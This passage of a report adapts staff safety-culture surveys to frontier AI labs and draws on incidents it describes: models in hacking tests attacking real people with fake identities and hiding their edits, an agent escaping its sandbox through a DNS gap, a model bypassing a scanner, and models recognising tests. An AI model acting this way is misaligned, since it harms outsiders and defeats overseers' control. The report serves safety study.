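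Another item should cover whether staff know the rules: "I know what safety information I may share with outside evaluators." OpenAI calls its policies "clear", but Korbak and colleagues say that staff were still developing some of them during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak and colleagues also ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A lab that included this item in a survey before such a dispute would at least know whether its staff understood the rules.

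The researchers also worry that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. A drop in scores after an event like this would suggest that they were right, but it wouldn't show that the dismissals were unfair. Managers should take the drop seriously even if the dismissals were fair, because someone who wrongly expects punishment will still stay silent.

All six statements need rewording. The table gives one main replacement for each.

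| DORA statement | Wording for an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Information is actively sought. | My team actively looks for evidence that would delay a release. |
| Messengers are not punished. | I could tell [recipient] about a serious safety problem without harming my career. |
| Responsibilities are shared. | I can name the person responsible for the safety of the model I work on. |
| Cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded. | Safety staff join my project early enough to change its plans. |
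| Failures are opportunities to improve. | After a failed safety test, my team looks for the cause before it runs the test again. |
| New ideas are welcomed. | My team welcomes ideas for making models safer, even when they slow our work. |

These edits go well beyond the minor changes DORA recommends, so a lab that wants to compare itself with DORA's respondents would have to include the original statements as well.

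### DORA's other questions

DORA's Core Model has 27 other groups of questions, on subjects from documentation to profitability. Most describe how pleasant or productive the work is, and a safety survey can drop them. The table covers those that seem most relevant to safety, including several that look useful but would mislead an AI lab.

| Subject of the item | Verdict | Wording for an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
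| A failing test stops deployment | Keep | A failing safety test will stop us from releasing a model. |
| Incident drills | Reword | In the past year, my team has practised withdrawing a model or shutting it down. |
| Tools for finding unknown problems | Reword | We have tools for finding model behaviour that nobody thought to test for. |
| Security tests throughout development | Reword | We test for safety problems throughout development. |
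| Confidence when automated tests pass | Drop | |
| Testing without the complete system | Drop | |
| Getting computing power without human approval | Drop | |
| Deploying on demand, and how often | Drop for models | |
| No code freezes | Drop for models | |
| Approval by a manager or outside body | Reword | A release that we can't undo needs approval from someone outside the team that built the model. |
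| Focus on users | Drop | |

"A failing test will stop the team from deploying the system" is one of DORA's best items for measuring safety culture at AI labs because it describes an event that staff can observe. A recent parallel is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision in September 2026, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

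One cancelled release doesn't show that failed tests usually stop a launch, at OpenAI or anywhere else. Safety tests are also often less clear-cut than software tests. If a model deceives people in 2% of conversations, for example, someone has to decide whether that is too many. The item works best if the lab sets the limit before it sees the result.

Incident drills also carry over well, provided that people practise on real systems. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, 49% of the elite group, the best at delivering software, tested switching an application to a backup, compared with 25% of low performers. Discussion exercises that didn't touch a real system were slightly more common among low performers, at 35% against 30% of the elite group.

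Only 40% of respondents said their organisations ran a disaster test on live systems at least once a year. A useful drill for an AI lab would be to actually withdraw a model under controlled conditions. Staff might discover that another product depends on the model, or that nobody on the night shift has permission to turn it off.

DORA's question about tools for finding "unknown unknowns" is valuable because a lab can't write a test for every way a model might behave badly. The lab should ask separately whether anyone uses the tools, since a monitoring system that nobody checks would still get a high score.

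Some of the other items would reward risky habits. Respondents who agree that they are confident in a release "when the automated tests pass" may trust the tests too much. Korbak and colleagues mention that AI models have started to detect when they are being evaluated, so a model may behave better in a test than afterwards.

Another item asks whether teams can do most of their testing without "an integrated test environment", where they could test the whole system. This independence speeds up ordinary software work. But in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, part of the problem was that agents writing one piece each were less likely to test the complete program.

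DORA also rates people's ability to get computing resources "without raising tickets or requiring human interaction". At an AI lab, a perfect score might mean one employee, or one AI agent using that employee's account, could start a large training run without anyone else's approval. The questions about user focus leave out people who may be harmed by a model they have never used.

The speed items would be particularly unfair to a careful AI lab. DORA's options for deployment frequency range from several times a day to less than once every six months, so a company that released one major model a year would get the worst score. DORA also treats it as good practice to have no code freezes, which are periods when nobody may change the shared code. But a lab has a good reason to freeze a model before safety testing, because otherwise it may release a different model from the one it tested.

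These items still suit the lab's ordinary software, such as apps and internal tools. An engineer who can fix a security hole in the company's app within an hour makes that app safer. The lab should use the items only for this software and leave the answers out of the safety score.

### DORA's case against approval boards

The harder question is who should approve changes. At many companies, a change advisory board from outside the team reviews important changes before deployment. DORA tested the effect of formal approval by such a board or a senior manager, and concluded that it harms software delivery.

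In DORA's 2019 data, respondents whose organisations had this kind of approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that these approvals were associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow releases, which leads teams to group changes into larger batches that fail more often.

Releasing changes in larger batches makes each release more likely to fail. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure, independently of the others. A weekly release with five changes has a 1 − 0.98⁵ chance of at least one failure, or about 10%. If the team waits 12 weeks and releases all 60 changes at once, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. The large release is also harder to repair, because any of the 60 changes could be the cause.

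But the expected number of faulty changes is 1.2 in both cases. The share of releases that fail can therefore rise when teams release less often, even if their code is no worse. The 2.6 figure has a similar weakness because DORA's performance groups depend partly on speed, and waiting for approval takes time by definition.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. DORA says that organisations often add approvals after their releases go wrong, so companies with unstable software would have more approval boards even if the boards helped. DORA's conclusion that extra approval "will make things worse" is stronger than a single survey can support.

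Evidence from British finance is mixed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, studied how firms change their technology. The law firm HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that review boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, and that some had never rejected one. Major changes were still twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. According to Simmons & Simmons, another law firm, the regulator suggested that boards might be doing more "flight control" than quality control, meaning that they may mainly keep changes from interfering with each other.

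A high approval rate is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove a board is useless. Teams may fix weak proposals before submitting them because they know someone will check. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the same review found that firms with longer-established governance arrangements had higher success rates for their changes, though those firms may also have been better run in other ways.

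DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review every change and that automated tests catch mistakes early. It warns that people far from a change may not understand its effects, and that reviewing every change in the same way leaves too little attention for the dangerous ones. It recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes and gives boards a role in decisions that weigh time to market against business risk.

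The release of a powerful new model is clearly such a decision, so DORA's written advice is compatible with a release gate. Its survey items are cruder. For example, "All significant changes must be approved by a senior manager prior to implementation" applies equally to a new checkout page and a model that might help someone build a weapon.

DORA also found that respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group. AI labs could adapt this into an item such as "I know which changes need approval from outside my team, and how to get it." Clear rules would help whether the lab required many approvals or few.

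### Releases that nobody can undo

DORA's approach depends on fast recovery. If a team can notice a bad change and reverse it within minutes, preventing every failure may take more work than repairing the occasional one. A release gate makes more sense when the harm continues after the lab discovers its mistake.

Suppose a release has a 2% chance of being dangerous and a gate would catch half of the dangerous releases. The gate then prevents a dangerous release 1% of the time. Suppose also that a dangerous release does one unit of harm per day, and that the delay from the gate is as bad as one unit of harm.

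- If the lab can stop the harm after one day, the gate prevents 0.01 units of harm on average, much less than it costs.
- If the harm continues for 1,000 days, the gate prevents 10 units on average, ten times what it costs.

These numbers are invented, and real harm is much harder to estimate. The example shows that the same gate can be wasteful for one release and well worth having for another, even if both are equally likely to go wrong.

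Publishing weights is the clearest case for a gate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can roll back all copies of a model once its weights are public. The developer can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone use it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that because open-weight releases are irreversible, everything a developer does before release matters more.

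A company that hosts a model on its own computers has more control. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the company can monitor use, cut off users and withdraw the model. But users may get around its safeguards, and withdrawing the model doesn't undo what they have already done with it, such as stealing a hospital's records.

Labs can also release a model in stages, for example by giving access to a few researchers before the public. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that gradual access lets developers and defenders monitor use at each step. This is probably the closest a lab can come to DORA's small batches, since it can't split a finished model into parts and release them one at a time. Releasing the weights openly is still irreversible, even if the earlier stages were gradual.

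The table suggests how approval could vary with the change.

| Change | Can the lab undo it? | Suitable approval |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the company's billing page | Usually within minutes | Review by a colleague and automated tests |
| Loosening a hosted model's safeguards | Yes, but people may misuse the model first | Safety tests and approval from outside the team |
| Releasing a new hosted model | It can withdraw the model but not reverse harm already done | Release gate, then access in stages |
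| Publishing a model's weights | No | Release gate with the strictest tests |

The case for a gate is weaker if attackers can already download an equally capable model, because holding back another one would barely delay them. It is also weaker if the reviewers have no real chance of finding the danger. A board that reads a summary from the product team and approves everything delays releases without making them much safer.

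Review by colleagues may not be enough for these releases, since they often want the launch too. In experiments by Srinivasan et al., having agents review one another's work did not reliably make teams safer, even when the agents were told to look for safety problems. Sending concerns to the manager for a decision was also unreliable. Human reviewers may do better, but a lab shouldn't assume that a peer review or a gate works just because it exists.

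Alongside the reworded approval item, a lab could ask people who have taken a model through a gate whether they agree with the statement "The last safety review of my team's model could have stopped its release." If most of them disagree, the gate is probably a formality.

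## Hazards of frontier model development that neither survey asks about

The items adapted so far all come from surveys of people who handle chemicals or run software. Unlike them, staff at AI labs work with a product that can act on its own or behave differently when it recognises a test. At least six hazards of this work have no good match in either survey, and the draft items for these hazards are new and untested.

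### The model acts on its own

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise in which each had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people instead. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

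The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the model's 43 runs, about a fifth, included such actions.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so customers would not have used them in this form. But AISI (2026) argues in a later post that the lessons also apply outside testing, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

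The closest item in either survey is the University of Maryland's question about prior approval. The version for AI labs asks whether a team gets outside approval "before it tries a new kind of risky experiment". That question would have missed the problem, because only the model was new. Open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. AISI admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

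Judging by AISI's actions, its staff could probably have scored highly on both surveys that month. When security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, the team began reviewing it within minutes and ended every run within an hour. AISI then published an account of its own mistakes and sought an independent review from METR. People who work like this could honestly agree that they look for information, learn from failures and don't punish messengers. But organisations often behave at their best after an alarm, so the scores might have been lower a week earlier.

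A survey of Anthropic's staff would have been even less likely to detect the problem, because AISI chose the settings. The same difficulty arises when a lab hires another company to build its tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

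A suitable new survey item is "Before we run a more capable model, my team reconsiders what it can reach outside the test." Anyone who sets up tests can answer this by remembering what happened with the last model. The lab should also ask staff who arrange tests with outside partners, since they may be the only employees who know what access the model will have.

### Danger before release

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was doing search tasks on a stored copy of the web and should have had no access to the live internet. But it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot.

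OpenAI stopped a training run, then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The pause ended on 1 October. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company expects to "hit pause" again.

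DORA's measures would not have detected any of this. Its change fail rate counts bad deployments, and this agent was still in training. DORA's best safety item, that a failing test stops deployment, also covers only deployment, so every engineer at OpenAI could have agreed with it on 20 September while the agent was contacting the chatbot.

High scores on either survey could easily have coexisted with the event, though this too is an inference. The weakness was a technical gap that OpenAI hadn't found, and the response was fast. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. Stopping an expensive training run over one such alert is the kind of behavior a safety survey is meant to detect. Still, OpenAI's scores might not have been high. The dispute over its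 three dismissed researchers became public only weeks later, and some staff might already have given the messenger item a low score.

A model may also be at its least safe before release. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Company rules have often focused on later stages. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models that reached "Critical", a higher threshold than the one for safeguards before deployment.

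OpenAI describes a model, built to work for long periods, that deliberately got around a scanner during internal use. Its comments to the user disclosed this. OpenAI paused internal use and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions, because "each step can look acceptable on its own". An employee who approved each step could therefore believe that the approval process was working well.

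In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs offline, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Survey items about public release cover the review before external deployment but miss the earlier one, before staff use a model.

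The new item should ask about something that happens during training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff must pause a run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. A lab with a similar rule could ask whether staff agree that "The last time my team could not explain a safety alert during training, we paused the run." Respondents would also need the option "This has not happened". Asking about the last occasion is better than asking whether people are free to pause, because a team may have that freedom and never use it.

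### Tests that the model recognises

Many of the adapted items depend on safety tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, it will pass, and a team that strictly follows its test results may still release a dangerous model.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026).

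AISI ran into the same problem when it investigated the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another newer Claude model, in none.

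The newer Claude models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model reliably acts as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the large apparent improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

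Anthropic's own simulations gave very different figures. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* puts the share of runs with severely harmful actions at about 30% for Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Both organisations found an improvement, but the rate for Mythos 5.1 was about 100 times higher in Anthropic's simulations. The two organisations used different set-ups and counted different behaviour, so both figures may be right, but neither reliably indicates how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

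Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. The model might have been more careful with real people, though attacking them was against its instructions either way.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Mythos 5 almost never mentioned an alignment test while working, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. Earlier, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that two Claude models could tell test material from real use when prompted.

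One item could be "Before we rely on a safety test, someone checks whether the model recognised it as a test." The item is about the check because most employees could only guess what the model recognised, but people who run tests know whether anyone looked into it. A low score would mean that the lab is basing release decisions on results it hasn't examined properly.

### Agents that answer no survey

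Suppose five engineers supervise 50 AI agents that write code and run experiments. A survey that all five engineers complete covers only 9% of the project's workers, if agents count as workers. Items that begin with "On my team" also become ambiguous, because some engineers will count the agents as part of their team and others won't. DORA found in 2025 that AI use goes with more unstable software, which is one reason to care whether their answers include the agents.

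A lab could also give the questionnaire to its agents, but AISI's experiments suggest that the agents' answers would be of little use. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work. Järviniemi and colleagues took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then had the model either continue the task in a simulation or answer questions about it.

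After about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise, but after 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked after stating that an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Even so, a lab could not treat "I would never harm an outsider" as evidence about an agent's conduct.

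The people who approve the agents' work are a better source. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), explains why approvers need attention. Writing a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system. Now that AI can draft one, a safety case may be coherent even if no one understands its argument.

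Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show that they understand a safety argument by explaining it, reasoning with it, predicting from it, challenging it and revising it. They designed tests of these abilities but haven't tried them on anyone, so nobody knows how practical the tests are.

People can't review all model activity themselves. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. One person reading a flagged record every minute would need about 77 years of full-time work to finish. Using a model was sensible, but someone still has to know how often it makes mistakes when reviewing records.

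The lab could therefore include the survey item "I understand the AI-written work I approve well enough to explain it to a colleague." People tend to overrate themselves on questions like this, as the laboratory supervisors in Faulconer and colleagues' survey seem to have done with protective equipment. The lab could check the answers by asking a few respondents to explain something they recently approved.

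### Severe harm without a warning history

Survey items about near misses are based on the assumption that small failures come before large ones and resemble them, which is often true of spills and website outages. An AI lab might have no similar smaller failures before its first severe one, and a team with no near misses to record could easily score well on items about record-keeping.

AI labs had plenty of warnings in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face, the AISI incident and the September escape were failures that could have been much worse, and the organisations involved changed their practices afterwards. A survey item on near misses is useful for events like these.

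But a lab can only learn from the failures it finds. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. The search missed a group of records containing a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. For about seven months, staff could truthfully have reported that they knew of no such failure.

The next model may also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft manufacturer can learn a lot from the past failures of similar aircraft, but an AI lab can learn less from the failures of earlier models if a new model can do things that none of them could.

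A clean record is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no severe failure. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of that result would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the lab could not confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a model would cause about 3,000 severe failures in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may not be true. Some mistakes, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, also can't be reversed once the lab discovers them.

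A new item could be "In the past year, my team has changed a plan to prevent a kind of harm that has never happened." Staff can answer it by recalling an actual decision. It's the weakest of the six draft items, because a team might prepare for a far-fetched danger while ignoring a more likely one. Teams whose work is harmless would also have little reason to agree with it, so the lab should compare only teams with serious hazards.

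### Staff who think the project is too dangerous

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models there and, before that, at OpenAI. Coxon wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were "locked in a race to get there first".

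Two senior colleagues who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed with some of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In university laboratories, by contrast, senior people consistently rate safety higher than junior people do. Marks was giving a personal impression, but if he's right, a survey at an AI lab could find that leaders are no more optimistic than their staff and still miss a serious disagreement about the company's direction.

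The nearest adapted item is "I feel comfortable reporting a safety problem even if my report delays a release." Hubinger and Marks might well agree with it, since they publicly discussed possible human extinction under their own names. But Coxon's complaint was that the companies keep building. Items about reporting are written as if someone can fix the problem and the work can then continue, so an employee who thinks the work should stop can't express that view by answering them. Neither survey has an item about competitors, although fear of being overtaken is central to Coxon's account.

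Coxon is not alone in wanting a different pace. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. It's hard to tell from this number how common the view is, because people chose whether to sign, and some who agreed may have been afraid to. Those who signed also don't necessarily want their own projects to stop. The companies themselves have signed a letter on pacing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. An anonymous survey with a high response rate would give a much better estimate of how many staff hold each view.

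Resignations can also raise the scores when a survey is repeated. Suppose a team of ten rates the statement "It is right for us to keep building this model", and eight people answer 5 while two answer 1. The average is 4.2. If the two objectors resign and nobody replaces them, the average rises to 5.0 without anyone changing their mind. A lab should therefore ask departing employees the same questions and report the number of departures next to the scores.

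The new item should ideally ask about something staff have heard: "Senior leaders have told us what evidence would make the company stop developing a more capable model." Employees can answer this whatever their view of extinction risk. A low score would mean that people with serious doubts don't know what could change the company's course. A high score would be more convincing if respondents also wrote down the evidence and their answers matched.

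The lab could also ask staff directly whether the project should continue. AI researchers have answered questions about extreme risks before. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Answers to such questions should stay out of the safety climate score because they are forecasts and value judgments, and a worried team may still work very carefully.

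### What a survey should leave to other methods

Some of these hazards are mainly matters for technical controls or audits, and a staff survey should not be faulted for missing them. After the September escape, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment. The models found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are sealed-off simulated computers. A survey asking employees how safe they felt would not have revealed these weaknesses.

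AISI's response to its incident was also largely technical. It is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test. It will also check that each exercise has a legitimate solution, because faulty instructions had made the task look impossible in some of the July runs. Outside investigators may learn more than a survey would about what happened and why. Anthropic says METR's investigation of the company's four incidents includes access to transcripts and to employees who are free to share confidential information.

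This objection is convincing where a machine can record the answer, but weaker where people decide whether to use a control. AISI could have restricted internet access earlier, and OpenAI's staff had to decide that an alert was serious enough to stop the run. An auditor might confirm that an alert system exists without learning that engineers routinely dismiss its alerts. AISI admits that some of the July attacks nearly worked, and that attentive people stopped them where no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

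Of these hazards, a survey can best cover danger before release and staff doubts about the project. It can partly cover the hazards of models acting on their own, recognising tests or doing the lab's work, because people decide what access to give the models, which test results to trust and what work to approve. It is of little use for severe harm that has no precedent.

| Hazard | What staff can report | Better evidence for the rest |
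|---|---|---|
| The model acts on its own | Whether anyone reconsidered its access | Network controls and live monitoring |
| Danger before release | Whether the team paused after an unexplained alert | Records of alerts and pauses |
| Tests that the model recognises | Whether anyone checked for recognition | Experiments on the model |
| Agents that answer no survey | Whether people understand what they approve | Activity logs and spot checks |
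| Severe harm without a warning history | Whether a team has planned for new kinds of harm | Hazard analysis and outside review |
| Staff who think the project is too dangerous | What they believe and what leaders have told them | Interviews with people who leave |

A lab with good records of its alerts and pauses could use them in place of the item on pausing. It would still need the item on what leaders have told staff, because leaders may believe they have explained something that most employees never heard.

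## Building and testing an adapted questionnaire

There are more draft items than most people would willingly answer, and nobody has tested them on AI lab staff. Turning them into a usable questionnaire takes several steps, and the order matters because statistical analysis can't correct most early mistakes.

### Choosing the decision first

A lab should start by identifying a decision that the survey results could change. If its safety team is deciding which projects to visit first, rough scores are enough, because the visits will correct some of the errors. If the board wants to know whether the release gate works, it needs a few specific items answered by people who have taken a model through the gate. Using scores to set managers' bonuses would require much better evidence than any of these items have, and it would give managers a reason to pressure their staff.

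It helps to write down in advance what the lab will do about each result, because staff notice when a survey leads to no change. For example, the lab could commit to changing who may pause a project if fewer than half of its engineers say they can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) surveyed its own employees under a law that requires yearly safety culture assessments through 2031. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents found the FAA survey easy to use. But of six favourable statements about it, they agreed least with the statement that managers would make meaningful improvements.

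The lab should also decide who will see the results. The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that under voluntary rules an AI company shares only what it wants and hides the rest. A company could do the same with survey scores by publishing them only in good years. Promising the full results to an outside auditor before the first round would make that harder.

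### Assembling 24 items

The table shows one possible selection of items. Ten draw on the university surveys, nine draw on DORA's questions, and five address the hazards that neither covers.

| Block | Number of items | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| My research lead | 4 | Putting safety above research results; enforcing safety rules; giving feedback on safety; checking the work regularly |
| My team | 9 | Outside approval for risky experiments; recording failed safeguards; a second person's approval before weakening safeguards; looking for evidence that would delay a release; finding the cause of a failed safety test; welcoming safety ideas that slow the work; reconsidering a more capable model's access; checking whether a model recognised a test; pausing after an unexplained alert |
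| I | 7 | Hearing how my work could harm outsiders; being able to pause the work; being able to tell my manager, the board or an outside evaluator about a serious problem (three items); naming the person responsible for the model's safety; understanding the AI-written work I approve |
| Senior leaders | 4 | Delaying a release when safety tests are unfinished; stopping a release when a safety test fails; seeing test results in time to act; saying what evidence would stop development |

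Every item uses the same scale, from 1 ("Strongly disagree") to 5 ("Strongly agree"), plus a "No basis for judging" option. The questionnaire omits the item on harm that has never happened because it was the weakest of the new items. The research ethics measure and the questions on hazard and control stay separate.

Each block has one referent, so respondents don't switch between their team and the company from one line to the next. The lab should define each referent at the top of its block. Beus and colleagues did something similar by first asking respondents how many coworkers reported to the same supervisor, which made them picture the right group. The definition of "my team" should also say that it means people, and that an AI agent's work counts as the work of whoever supervises it.

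The "I" items cover what the company has told respondents or lets them do, so for these items, unlike the rest, the share of people who agree is more useful than an average. Managers can act on the finding that 40 percent of engineers are able to pause their work, but not on an average of 3.1.

### What heavy rewording costs

The rewording of the DORA items goes well beyond the minor changes that DORA's *generative organizational culture* guide recommends. Evidence about how closely the original items correlate with each other, or how well they predict software delivery, therefore doesn't apply to the reworded items, and their scores can't be compared with those of companies that used the original wording.

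The university items have the same problem wherever a lab has changed more than a job title in the wording. This loss is smaller than it may seem, because DORA's published evidence on the statements is thin and dated. But although the adapted items come from respected surveys, they start with no evidence of their own.

A lab can partly address this gap by including the six original statements in its pilot. If people who score high on the originals almost always score high on the reworded versions, the reworded versions probably measure little beyond general contentment with the team. A moderate correlation would be more encouraging.

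All rewording should happen before the first full survey. Worthington and colleagues warn that even small changes in wording can have unpredictable effects, so they recommend using identical items each year. They followed this advice for a set of questions on voluntary reporting, which they copied unchanged from an earlier FAA survey.

### How the FAA cut 700 items to 75

The FAA survey is a good example of careful item selection. The four researchers who developed it started with 13 existing questionnaires from aviation, nuclear power and other fields, which together contained over 700 items. They also defined safety culture in advance by the ten traits in an International Atomic Energy Agency model, which include a questioning attitude and an environment where people can raise concerns without fear.

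The researchers then reduced the list in three stages:

1. **Relevance.** Each researcher sorted the items by trait, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. About 300 items fitted the model.
2. **Expert ratings.** A separate group of specialists rated how well each item measured what it was supposed to measure, from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped items that averaged below 70, leaving 146.
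3. **Staff ratings.** FAA representatives rated whether employees in their own units could understand and answer each item, from 0 to 10. Dropping those below 7 left 75.

An AI lab could do this on a small scale in a week or two. The staff ratings are particularly useful because safety specialists may not know what an engineer on another floor can observe.

Because managers and other stakeholders wanted a short survey, the FAA gave each person only two randomly chosen items for each trait, or 20 of the 75. On average, fewer than 800 of the 2,879 respondents answered any given item, and many fewer answered any particular pair. This left too many gaps in the data for the researchers to check whether the items formed ten groups. They strongly recommend giving everyone all the items next time.

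An AI lab does not need to copy this. Each FAA respondent answered up to 32 questions, including background questions and questions about the survey itself, in a median time of 7.6 minutes. A 24-item questionnaire with a few background questions should take no longer.

An earlier FAA questionnaire, for aircraft maintenance, has had more testing. In a validation report, the FAA says data from 987 people in five organisations gave initial evidence that the questionnaire's scores were related to outcomes such as errors and rule-breaking. A questionnaire needs this kind of evidence even if its items are well chosen.

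### Testing the wording

Before sending out the questionnaire, the lab should interview perhaps a dozen staff from different jobs. Each person reads an item aloud, answers it and explains how they chose the answer. An engineer may count a friend on the neighbouring project as "outside the project", or think of a data leak when reading "a serious safety problem". If several people misread an item, it needs new wording.

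Having staff rate draft items is a weaker test than listening to people answer them. The FAA's final items had all passed the staff ratings, yet some traits, which concerned organisational processes such as how the agency identifies and fixes problems, drew more than 20% neutral answers or more than 10% "Don't know". Worthington and colleagues suggest that the items may not have applied to everyone, or that some people were reluctant to answer truthfully. A few interviews beforehand might have shown which explanation was right.

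Interviews also catch items that ask several things at once. Beus and colleagues removed 342 badly written items from their pool, including many of this kind. Results from such items can mislead. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a poll in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about safety concerns, according to the company Movchan Agency. But the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who had let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count towards the 82%.

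A pilot then tests the whole process on a small group, which Worthington and colleagues suggest should be about 10% of the expected respondents. Their own survey went out with a small office missing from the list of answers, and they corrected the list the next morning after respondents pointed out the omission.

The pilot should include the analysis, since mistakes there are harder to see. In the FAA survey, the statement "I found the survey unnecessarily complex" averaged 1.09, with a standard deviation of 1.02. Answers from 1 to 5 could not produce those figures, because with an average of 1.09 the standard deviation can be at most about 0.6. The analysts may have counted "Don't know" as 0. If so, the average of 2.67 for whether managers would make improvements is also too low, and staff may have been less cynical than it suggests. An AI lab should leave "No basis for judging" out of its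 averages and report how many people chose it.

### Knowing who is answering

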